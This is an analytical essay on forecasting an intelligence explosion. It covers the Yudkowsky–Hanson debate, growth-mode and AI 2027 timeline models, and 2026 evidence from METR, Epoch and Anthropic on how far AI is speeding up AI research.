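Engineers can plot a moon rocket's course before anyone has launched one, because they can predict each part of the problem precisely. Someone planning an ordinary project usually does better with an outside view, based on how similar projects went, because planners tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. But when something new changes the underlying causes, people can't agree on which past cases are similar. Yudkowsky thought the best option then was a *weak inside view*, in which the forecaster considers the causes but draws only rough conclusions, and only where the support strongly favors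 one side.

Yudkowsky was willing to say that progress should speed up if engineers thought a million times faster, but not that the doubling time should halve. He was surprised when Hanson suggested checking his theory against past growth rates, because it had never occurred to him that he should derive numbers from it. This makes the method less useful to a forecaster who needs a date.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he could not think of a historical case in which such causal reasoning had conflicted with a trend extended across a change in causes. The shift in the Phillips curve comes close, but one case from economics is very little evidence.

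Yudkowsky and Hanson were both less certain than their dispute suggests. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the historical series of growth rates did not continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability of between a quarter and a half.

### Each method's hard case

Yudkowsky asked Hanson which abstractions that had been tested before human intelligence existed could have predicted it. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence an observer at the time would have had, and that some observers might well have had too little.

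The best-tested trend two million years ago would have been a poor guide to what followed. By one estimate that Hanson uses elsewhere, the largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years for half a billion years. An observer who extended that trend to the present would have expected the largest brains to grow by another 4%, and could not have predicted farming or cities from it.

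Causal reasoning might not have done much better. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had watched the universe from the beginning and then saw the first molecule that could copy itself. He did not claim that he would have foreseen birds and people if he had been that mind, and he might have expected the copies to fill their tidal pool and stop. But he would at least have known that something new was happening, and could have widened his range of forecasts. The two examples support wide margins of error more than they support either method.

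The main danger of causal reasoning is that people can fit a causal story to the conclusion they want. Yudkowsky saw this danger in his opponents' arguments, and in *Hard Takeoff* he mocked the idea that returns would diminish by exactly the right amount, with bumps in exactly the right places, to keep growth smooth once AI improved itself. But someone who wants to predict an explosion can just as easily assume that returns diminish very slowly, and the evidence on software research is consistent with either assumption.

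A forecaster can guard against this by writing down what the story rules out. Yudkowsky did so the next day, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. He ruled out a crude AI improving itself to the level of a very smart human and then stopping. He also ruled out programmers pushing an AI steadily past that level without it ever understanding its own workings and setting off an intelligence explosion. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers would push AI smoothly up to average human ability, and said that this would count against him to some degree. METR's time horizons rose fairly steadily for years while people did most of the research, which looks a lot like that unlikely case. This doesn't refute him, because he had allowed for it and his stronger claims concern what happens later.

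### How many new assumptions are too many

Hanson prefers tested models, but nobody can apply one to machine researchers without changing it. His own paper on machine intelligence added machine workers to a standard growth model. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions could be added to a tested model before it counted as untested. Hanson answered that this was a matter of degree.

That is a sensible answer, but counting assumptions is a poor way to measure the degree, because a single small change can produce nearly the whole result. Yudkowsky's researcher-time model changes Moore's law only by measuring it in researcher time instead of calendar time. In the learning-by-doing version of Hanson's model, a slight cut in labour's exponent was enough to make the economy grow many times faster.

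Running the model with and without each new assumption shows how much the forecast depends on it. If the forecast barely changes, the old model's record still supports it. If most of the forecast comes from the new assumption, that record provides little support for the forecast, and the assumption needs its own evidence.

### Growth that doubles in weeks

Although Hanson insisted on vetting, he concluded in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the world economy might start doubling every few weeks. He based this on a model of the whole of human economic history as a few exponential curves.

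He used 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of them come from estimates of population, because until recently people lived close to subsistence, so output rose roughly in line with their number. The simplest version of the model adds up several kinds of economy, each with its own steady growth:

output = a × 2^(t/d₁) + b × 2^(t/d₂) + …

Here *t* is time in years, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the doubling times, and *a* and *b* are the starting sizes. A new kind of economy, such as farming, is at first too small to affect the total, but it doubles so much faster than the old one that it eventually dominates. Hanson calls each kind of economy a *growth mode*. He prefers a version that replaces the sum with the constant-elasticity formula, so that the change from one mode to the next can be sudden or gradual.

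| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold |

If the next speed-up is the same size as one of the three earlier ones, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The timing is less clear. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next growth mode will take over around 2070. But if each mode enlarges the economy by the same amount, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In one of Hanson's illustrations, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had since two million BC.

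In the 2008 debate, Hanson gave a doubling time of a week to a month and thought the transition would take a few years at most. He and Yudkowsky disagreed more about whether a single AI could bring about such a change. Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

### Why so few modes are weak evidence

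Hanson noted that 1.3 to 2.3 weeks was a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate. The range is narrow because it rests on only three speed-ups, one of which compares the growth of brains with the growth of an economy. Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as those three, it has a one-in-four chance of being the largest of the four and a one-in-four chance of being the smallest, so the chance that it falls outside the earlier range is one half.

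The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits almost as well as Hanson's preferred formula, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but it splits the industrial era into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. The speed-ups then range from about fourfold to more than 250-fold, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. Hanson preferred his formula partly because he could find no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode.

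He also tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting growth over the next century. The economy grew 37-fold, and the plain sum predicted 35-fold. The preferred version, which gives the precise estimate, did worse. It predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020.

Since Hanson built his model, the world economy has also grown more slowly than the model implies. His preferred fit, in which a growth mode with a 6.3-year doubling time takes over in 2020, implies that the economy was doubling about every 13 years in the early 2000s and accelerating. David Roodman reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 19 years. Two decades is a short period for a model that covers two million years, but these years are among the few data points that Hanson could not have used to build it.

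Economic history can also support a different abstraction. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced the separate modes with continuous acceleration. In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × y^B

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Roodman adds random shocks and depreciation. He estimates *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In this model, output goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047.

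Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, rather than as a literal forecast. He thinks growth could either speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. The model fits recent history poorly, since American output per person has grown at a steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. In 2000, Hanson had fitted a simpler curve of this kind, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%.

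If growth comes in modes, it could stay steady until shortly before the next acceleration, whereas Roodman's equation implies a gradual rise. The data do not clearly favour either model, and a commenter on the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that people rarely measure systematically how well such models fit. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, finds no very strong reason to think that growth modes follow a regular pattern, but still calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. It adds that both approaches suggest a dramatic acceleration this century.

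By Hanson's own standard, the growth modes are only partly vetted. Economists have used exponential growth to describe many periods, but Hanson wrote that he knew of nobody who had formally modelled long-run history as a sequence of exponential modes. The claim that successive speed-ups are similar in size was therefore new, and he immediately applied it to a very distant case. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he proposed testing the model against the past. If hunting was a single mode, human capacity should have grown fairly smoothly throughout that era, apart from temporary disasters. He acknowledged that the data from that era are poor.

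### What later events settled

Hanson continued to argue for tested abstractions in *Vet Abstractions*, where he wrote that educated people trust abstract reasoning too much and that this was his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggested checking an abstraction's claims against examples, or comparing what related abstractions imply about the same case. A reader replied that respected communities in medicine and physics had vetted ideas for centuries and still got most things wrong until they began to rely on experiments and mathematical proof. This is a good objection to Hanson's appeal to thousands of researchers, because their use of an abstraction is evidence for it only to the extent that its failures would have shown up.

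Hanson's advice about timing fits his views on vetting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources for other things in the meantime. Waiting produces more nearby cases to test theories on. But if growth could change as quickly as his own model implies, only a few years might pass between the first clear evidence and the end of the transition.

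The AI researcher Richard Ngo ran into the same difficulty when he debated Yudkowsky years after Hanson did. He thought that, as in 2008, their different attitudes to high-level abstractions had limited how much they could achieve by discussing particular questions, and that those attitudes were themselves hard to pin down. He suggested that people try to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to derive his conclusions for themselves. This could also test a causal account. If several people start from the same account and reach different conclusions, it doesn't constrain the forecast much.

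About fifteen years after the 2008 debate, one reader scored the predictions that events had since tested. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering millions of facts by hand. He had dismissed it, while Hanson thought it promising, and language models have since far surpassed it. Hanson also thought software copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI than after it, which now looks wrong.

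Hanson better predicted how AI systems would develop. Yudkowsky expected them to be so different that an improvement to one would be hard to use in another. Hanson expected designs to become more alike, as they had in other industries, and most leading systems came to use the same basic type of neural network. Yudkowsky had also estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Progress in the following years required enormous computing power, whose importance Hanson had emphasised more.

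The reader concluded that Hanson had done slightly better overall and that relying on tested abstractions looked like a good policy. Others disputed several of the scores. Some gave Yudkowsky the point about sharing between AIs, because developers mostly train new models from scratch instead of transferring what old ones have learned. One argued, about computing power, that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's papers than with today's chips. Another thought that a prediction may never have been a real forecast if people still disagree about its result after its date has passed.

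The scores are also weak evidence about the two methods. Hanson based his prediction about brain copies on the kind of reasoning he recommends, extending existing trends and accepting the opinions of experienced AI researchers. Yudkowsky gave a numerical estimate for desktop computers, although he had said a weak inside view could not support numerical forecasts. None of the scored predictions tested how fast progress would be once AI did most of the research.

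### Questions for any candidate

Hanson's approach mainly concerns where people have tested an abstraction, and Yudkowsky's mainly concerns whether the causes behind it will stay the same. A forecaster can ask about both:

- What does the abstraction hold fixed?
- Would the new situation change that?
- Where have people tested it?
- Which rivals fit the same data about equally well?
- What near-term result would count against it?

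The table applies these questions to four abstractions that a forecaster might use for an intelligence explosion.

| | Trend by date | Researcher time | Returns to research | Growth modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The growth of research effort | Progress per year of researcher time | The effects of crowding and difficulty | The size of the speed-up between modes |
| Would machine researchers change it? | Yes | Yes, if factories or experiments can't keep up | Crowding probably, difficulty less so | Unclear, because nobody knows what sets it |
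| Tests so far | Past costs of 53 technologies | None, since human thought has kept the same speed | Human research on chips and software | Two economic transitions, with poor data |
| Close rivals | Cumulative production | Trend by date | Other mixtures of crowding and difficulty | Continuous acceleration |
| Evidence against it | Errors well beyond the stated margin | AI does most of the research and progress hardly speeds up | Research effort jumps and progress rises much less than predicted | World output keeps growing more slowly than the fitted curve |

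The trend by date has passed by far the most tests, but all of them come from periods when people did the research. It is still the best of the four choices for forecasting next year's chips, since much the same engineers will be at work. The returns to research are a better starting point for forecasting a world in which machines have replaced most of those engineers.

The researcher-time model hasn't been tested, but AI companies could begin to test it within a few years by comparing how much research their systems do with how fast the results improve. The growth modes are much harder to check because Hanson expects the next transition within a century or so, and a forecaster who has to decide now whether to believe in it can't wait to see if it happens.

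## Combining a curve with a feedback model and testing the forecast

Forecasters can extend a trend while people still do most of the research, then use a causal model as machines take over. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked this way since it published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It takes its starting pace from METR's time-horizon trend, then changes that pace with a model of AI-assisted research. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the group denies that it merely extends lines on graphs, but calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

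### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the model, this means roughly 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheap. The main method has four steps:

1. Start from the time horizon of the best system. In early 2025 this was about 15 minutes, at a success rate of 80%.
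2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
3. Choose how long each doubling takes, and whether later doublings take less time.
4. Speed up progress as AI starts to help with research, reaching about five times the normal rate of algorithmic progress when the superhuman coder arrives.

The forecasters were unsure of most of these values, so they ran the calculation many times with different ones and reported the spread of dates. Another method estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then adds time for everything else that real laboratory work requires.

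The choice in step 3 matters most. The table compares steady doubling with a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both assume that the first doubling starts in March 2025 and takes 4.5 months, and that AI doesn't help with research. The forecasters gave the second curve a little under half the probability.

| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
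|---|---|---|
| One month of work | September 2028 | July 2027 |
| Ten years of work | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 100 years of work | July 2032 | June 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | December 2028 |

On the accelerating curve, raising the requirement from one month to a century delays the result by less than a year, because the curve reaches infinity after 45 months.

The forecasters had two reasons to expect acceleration. A system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Longer tasks may also require few new skills, because someone who can manage a one-year project has little left to learn before managing a two-year one.

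### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model. titotal argued that these reasons were too weak to support the curve. They suggest that horizon growth will speed up eventually, but not that it has already begun to or that each doubling should take 10% less time. titotal also found that the model matched METR's past data poorly when run backwards, and that a graph the authors had shared publicly did not come from the model they had described. Several other curves fit the same points but gave very different dates.

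The critique is right that the data could show little. With the figures in the table above, steady doubling gives a horizon of 95 minutes after one year, and the accelerating curve gives 115 minutes. METR's margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction, so a year of measurements could not distinguish the two curves. But after three years, steady doubling gives 64 hours, and the accelerating curve gives about five years of work.

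Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that titotal had found a few mistakes and some poor explanations. They promised to fix most of these and paid titotal $500. They still thought that the model was worth publishing and that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland had already made changes in May that moved his dates somewhat later, and he agreed to make more. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the original forecast, gave a median in the early 2030s.

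The reply defends the claim that superhuman coders are a serious possibility by 2027, which is weaker than the claim titotal attacked. It requires only some chance that horizons accelerate. The model's median also depends on how large that chance is and how quickly the doubling times shorten, both of which the forecasters had to judge.

### Replacing the date with effective compute

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier model, which extended the time horizon by date. The new model relates the horizon to *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If research speeds up, effective compute grows faster and AI reaches the same horizon earlier.

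The model uses the time-horizon trend only to estimate how much effective compute an *Automated Coder* needs. According to AI Productivity (2026), a company has reached this milestone when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model then calculates how long reaching that amount of effective compute will take. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, and better judgement about which ones to run makes them more useful. The results make algorithms more efficient, though each further gain is harder to find. More effective compute makes AI better at both coding and choosing experiments, which feeds back into the research.

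Suppose horizons double every six months and better algorithms account for half of the growth in effective compute. If AI then doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 1.5 times as fast and horizons double every four months. The doubling time keeps falling if AI's contribution keeps growing faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

This version predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Productivity lists the switch to METR's enlarged task suite as one of three reasons for these changes.

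The AI Futures Model still depends on the shape of the curve. One setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this setting could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. One reader who made every doubling equally hard got 2042. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and METR's alternative has eight, none of which depends on the time horizon in this way, though having fewer parameters doesn't make the remaining assumptions better supported.

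The group has also graded its own predictions for 2025 from the *AI 2027* scenario. It judged that measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. This is useful evidence that the scenario was too fast at first, but it barely tests the feedback model, because AI was expected to contribute only modestly in 2025.

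### What should happen as AI does more research

At least three explanations fit a steady trend followed by a rise in AI's share of the research. They make different predictions about what would happen if a company took AI away from its researchers.

| Account | Pace as AI does more research | If researchers lost access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is weak | Stays on the old trend | Progress hardly slows |
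| Feedback outweighs growing difficulty | Doubling times keep getting shorter | Progress slows a lot |
| Feedback is strong, but harder problems cancel it | Stays on the old trend | Progress slows a lot |

A constant pace therefore doesn't show that AI is contributing little. A higher pace alone also doesn't show that growth will keep accelerating. A company that gives its researchers a useful tool may double its pace once and then stay at that new pace, like the man in Yudkowsky's example who buys a single bond.

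### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the measure could drift if newer models rate the same contribution higher.

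Even a perfect rating would measure how Anthropic divides its work, not how fast the work goes. If people no longer spent any time on 26% of the original work and moved to the rest, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if supervising Claude took much time, or if Claude's share consisted of extra tasks nobody would otherwise have done. It would be larger if Claude also sped up the other 74%. The increase since February does show that AI's role changed very quickly.

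Code output gives a larger figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, asks what this implies for research as a whole. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of that work. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding could then at most double their output. An eightfold rise means something else changed too. AI may also have sped up the other work, or engineers may now write code they would not have bothered with before. One reader, describing the second possibility, said his team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

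Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people find it hard to estimate such effects. Later polls on the company's internal messaging system gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that employees with access to the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Measured progress had only about doubled, so if the employees' estimate applies to research as a whole, either it was far too optimistic or most of the gain was lost before it reached the models.

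### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The two findings are compatible, because progress can be much faster without doubling in speed, and AI may be only one of the causes.

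METR then investigated from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks with data on staffing, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before comes from this assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with other causes more important in late 2025.

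If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. That is consistent with the system card's finding of less than a twofold effect, but the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a twofold effect. Lorica reports that the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

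Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed about some of the findings.

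The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These measures are too imprecise to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the disagreement is more about how to describe an uncertain estimate than about how fast progress was.

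### Epoch's Capabilities Index

METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes for models from many companies. AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any single benchmark, so Epoch combines many. It estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, using a curve of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

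The constant *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares benchmarks with other models.

The best score on the public index has risen about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no clear further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. If better algorithms have the same effect, a year of progress at the current pace equals a roughly tenfold increase in effective compute.

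A steady rise of 15 points a year thus means exponential growth in effective compute. But points don't measure usefulness or how hard the next improvement will be to find, so a straight line could hide either a growing research effort or growing help from AI. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist, and companies may train their models on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks. The index includes a model only after someone outside the company can test it.

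That last limitation explains part of the difference between Epoch's steady line and METR's doubling, because METR could include three models that Anthropic had trained since July but not released. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. A company that is still behind another can double its own pace without changing the pace of the best model in the world. The lower figure of 1.4 with other companies' models suggests that catching up contributed to the difference.

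If METR is right, the effect on algorithmic progress is larger than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that training compute has grown four to five times a year and algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year. For capabilities to improve twice as fast without faster growth in compute, algorithmic progress would have to be a little more than three times as fast. The *AI 2027* scenario didn't reach a threefold speed-up until early 2027, which supports Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic is several months ahead of it. Although the scenario's early predictions were too fast, it may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

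### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help is strong enough to keep progress accelerating if companies stop adding people and computing power. They multiply three numbers:

loop strength = r × e × s.

Here *r* is the returns to research, *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and *s* is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if the loop strength is above 1.

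They set *r* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year while staff and computing for experiments had also roughly tripled. With *s* at 6.5, *e* has to be above about 0.15, which means each ECI point must make research at least about 15% more productive.

The estimate of the actual value of *e* comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 9% per point.

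One turn of the loop illustrates the threshold. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, and when *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so 4.5 points multiply it by only about 1.5, and the next doubling takes longer than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain an overestimate, and a gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by a smaller factor. METR's survey of technical workers gave gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the paper also lists a 2026 estimate from Epoch that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. If research effort still triples, tenfold growth raises *r* to about 2.1. The table shows how much these choices matter.

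| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Loop strength with r = 1 | Loop strength with r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The feedback loop is too weak in five of the six cases, but it is strong enough under the most favourable assumptions. Two of the co-authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They could not rule out a substantial acceleration.

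The average over 16 points may also understate the current effect. Anthropic's employees said their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the later internal model. If research effort also doubled, and the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher, that step alone would meet the 15% threshold. Informal polls are poor evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect per point is rising. They note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

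The paper also suggests a way to estimate *e* from budgets. Earlier research implies that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI system. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running those systems, the extra point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The loop strength is then only 0.1 to 0.2, and the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running the systems to reach the threshold. Companies don't publish this share, and it would be one of the most useful numbers they could release.

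### Temporary spurts

Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of *kernels*, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations. If kernels already use half of a chip's capacity, perfect ones would only double the speed. AI is good at improving kernels because a computer can quickly check the result, but improvement stops at that limit. Checking whether a new design for an entire model is better is harder because someone has to train the model.

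*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the lower branches, but a large harvest on its first day doesn't mean it can reach the rest. A better robot reaches higher, so a series of new models could produce a series of spurts. Forecasts would be too high if they extrapolated from progress during a spurt and too low if they extrapolated from progress just after one.

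Progress could also speed up only on tasks that computers can check. AI might become much better at mathematics and at optimising its own software while improving at its old pace in messier work. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether progress has sped up across the whole range of abilities.

### Naam's reading and the case against it

According to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. The budget method gives the same range if running AI takes a tenth of research spending. As Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the argument, OpenAI's data show AI completing only short parts of the research process, and each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last. Progress therefore needs rapidly growing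 amounts of computing power and money, and public measures showed no acceleration when Naam wrote in September. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from the rising cost of each unit of research progress.

METR's investigation, published in November, is the best evidence against the last part of Naam's case. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models continued the faster trend. He concedes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mythos was reportedly larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so a single increase in size could explain such a jump. METR also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though readers can't examine its analysis because Anthropic redacted it. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts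 full automation of AI research less than a year away.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous open problems in about three years. He thinks AI research similarly rewards persistence and has many easy gains that nobody has had time to pursue. That supports a fast spurt, but the apple-picking model also implies one, and it doesn't imply that the spurt would last.

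METR's evidence should weaken Naam's claim that there has been no acceleration, at least for Anthropic, but it is much weaker evidence against his estimate of the feedback loop's strength. A pace of 1.9 times the old trend shows that something changed around October 2025. To show that the loop sustains itself, the pace would have to keep rising without ever larger inputs, and there are too few models since October 2025 to establish even that it keeps rising. Extrapolating to full automation within a year also assumes that the hardest parts of research will be automated at the same rate as coding was.

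Forecasters had not considered acceleration on this scale likely. In METR's August 2025 study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. If METR's later estimate is right, Anthropic's effective compute was growing about twice as fast by late 2026.

### Money and deliberate pauses

Research inputs have changed as AI has improved. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's AI use cost almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they were using a better model and using it much more. A forecaster who attributes the whole effect to the model's greater ability will overestimate *e*.

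Revenue adds to the problem by creating another feedback loop. Better AI brings in money that pays for more chips and staff, which help to build better AI. This loop depends on customers and investors, so it could slow down even if AI kept getting better at research. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but experiments, data and staff could still have contributed.

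Pauses have the opposite effect on the measured trend. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Suppose AI makes research 30% faster, but a company stops training for 12 weeks of the year. The company makes almost exactly a normal year's progress (1.3 × 40/52 = 1.0), and the public trend shows no acceleration. If the company instead delays releasing a finished model, the index stays flat and then jumps at release, even though the pace of research never changed.

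### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Dating each model by when its training ended would remove the effect of delayed releases. Companies could report a model's scores to an outside evaluator such as METR without releasing the model. They could also record the weeks in which they paused training, so that analysts could calculate progress per week of actual work.

To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of higher spending, a forecaster needs to know how much computing power it takes each year to reach the same result. OpenAI took a step toward this in November when, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, it published how the *perplexity* of its models had changed over time and proposed using this to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It is harder to distort than a benchmark of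 solved tasks, but it covers only the first stage of training, so it would miss gains from the later stages, where models learn to reason and use tools. Perplexity also falls when a company trains a larger model, so the company has to publish the computing power used as well.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for figures on algorithmic efficiency and for a breakdown of research spending between people, experiments and running AI. With several years of these figures, a forecaster could see whether each further gain in efficiency takes more research than the last. If it does, but the pace of gains stays constant, feedback and larger budgets are offsetting the growing difficulty.

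None of these records shows what would have happened without AI. The most direct test is to give randomly chosen research teams different models for several weeks, keep their staff and computing budgets the same, and measure how much each team improves a training run. Comparing the newest model with the previous one would estimate *e* directly, and comparing either with no AI would show how much a company already depends on it. Teams that know which model they have may work differently, and a few weeks is too short for projects that take months. But if a one-point improvement in the model raised the teams' output by 3%, Naam's estimate would look about right. A result consistently above 15% would mean the loop had probably passed the threshold, even if the public index was still rising in a straight line.
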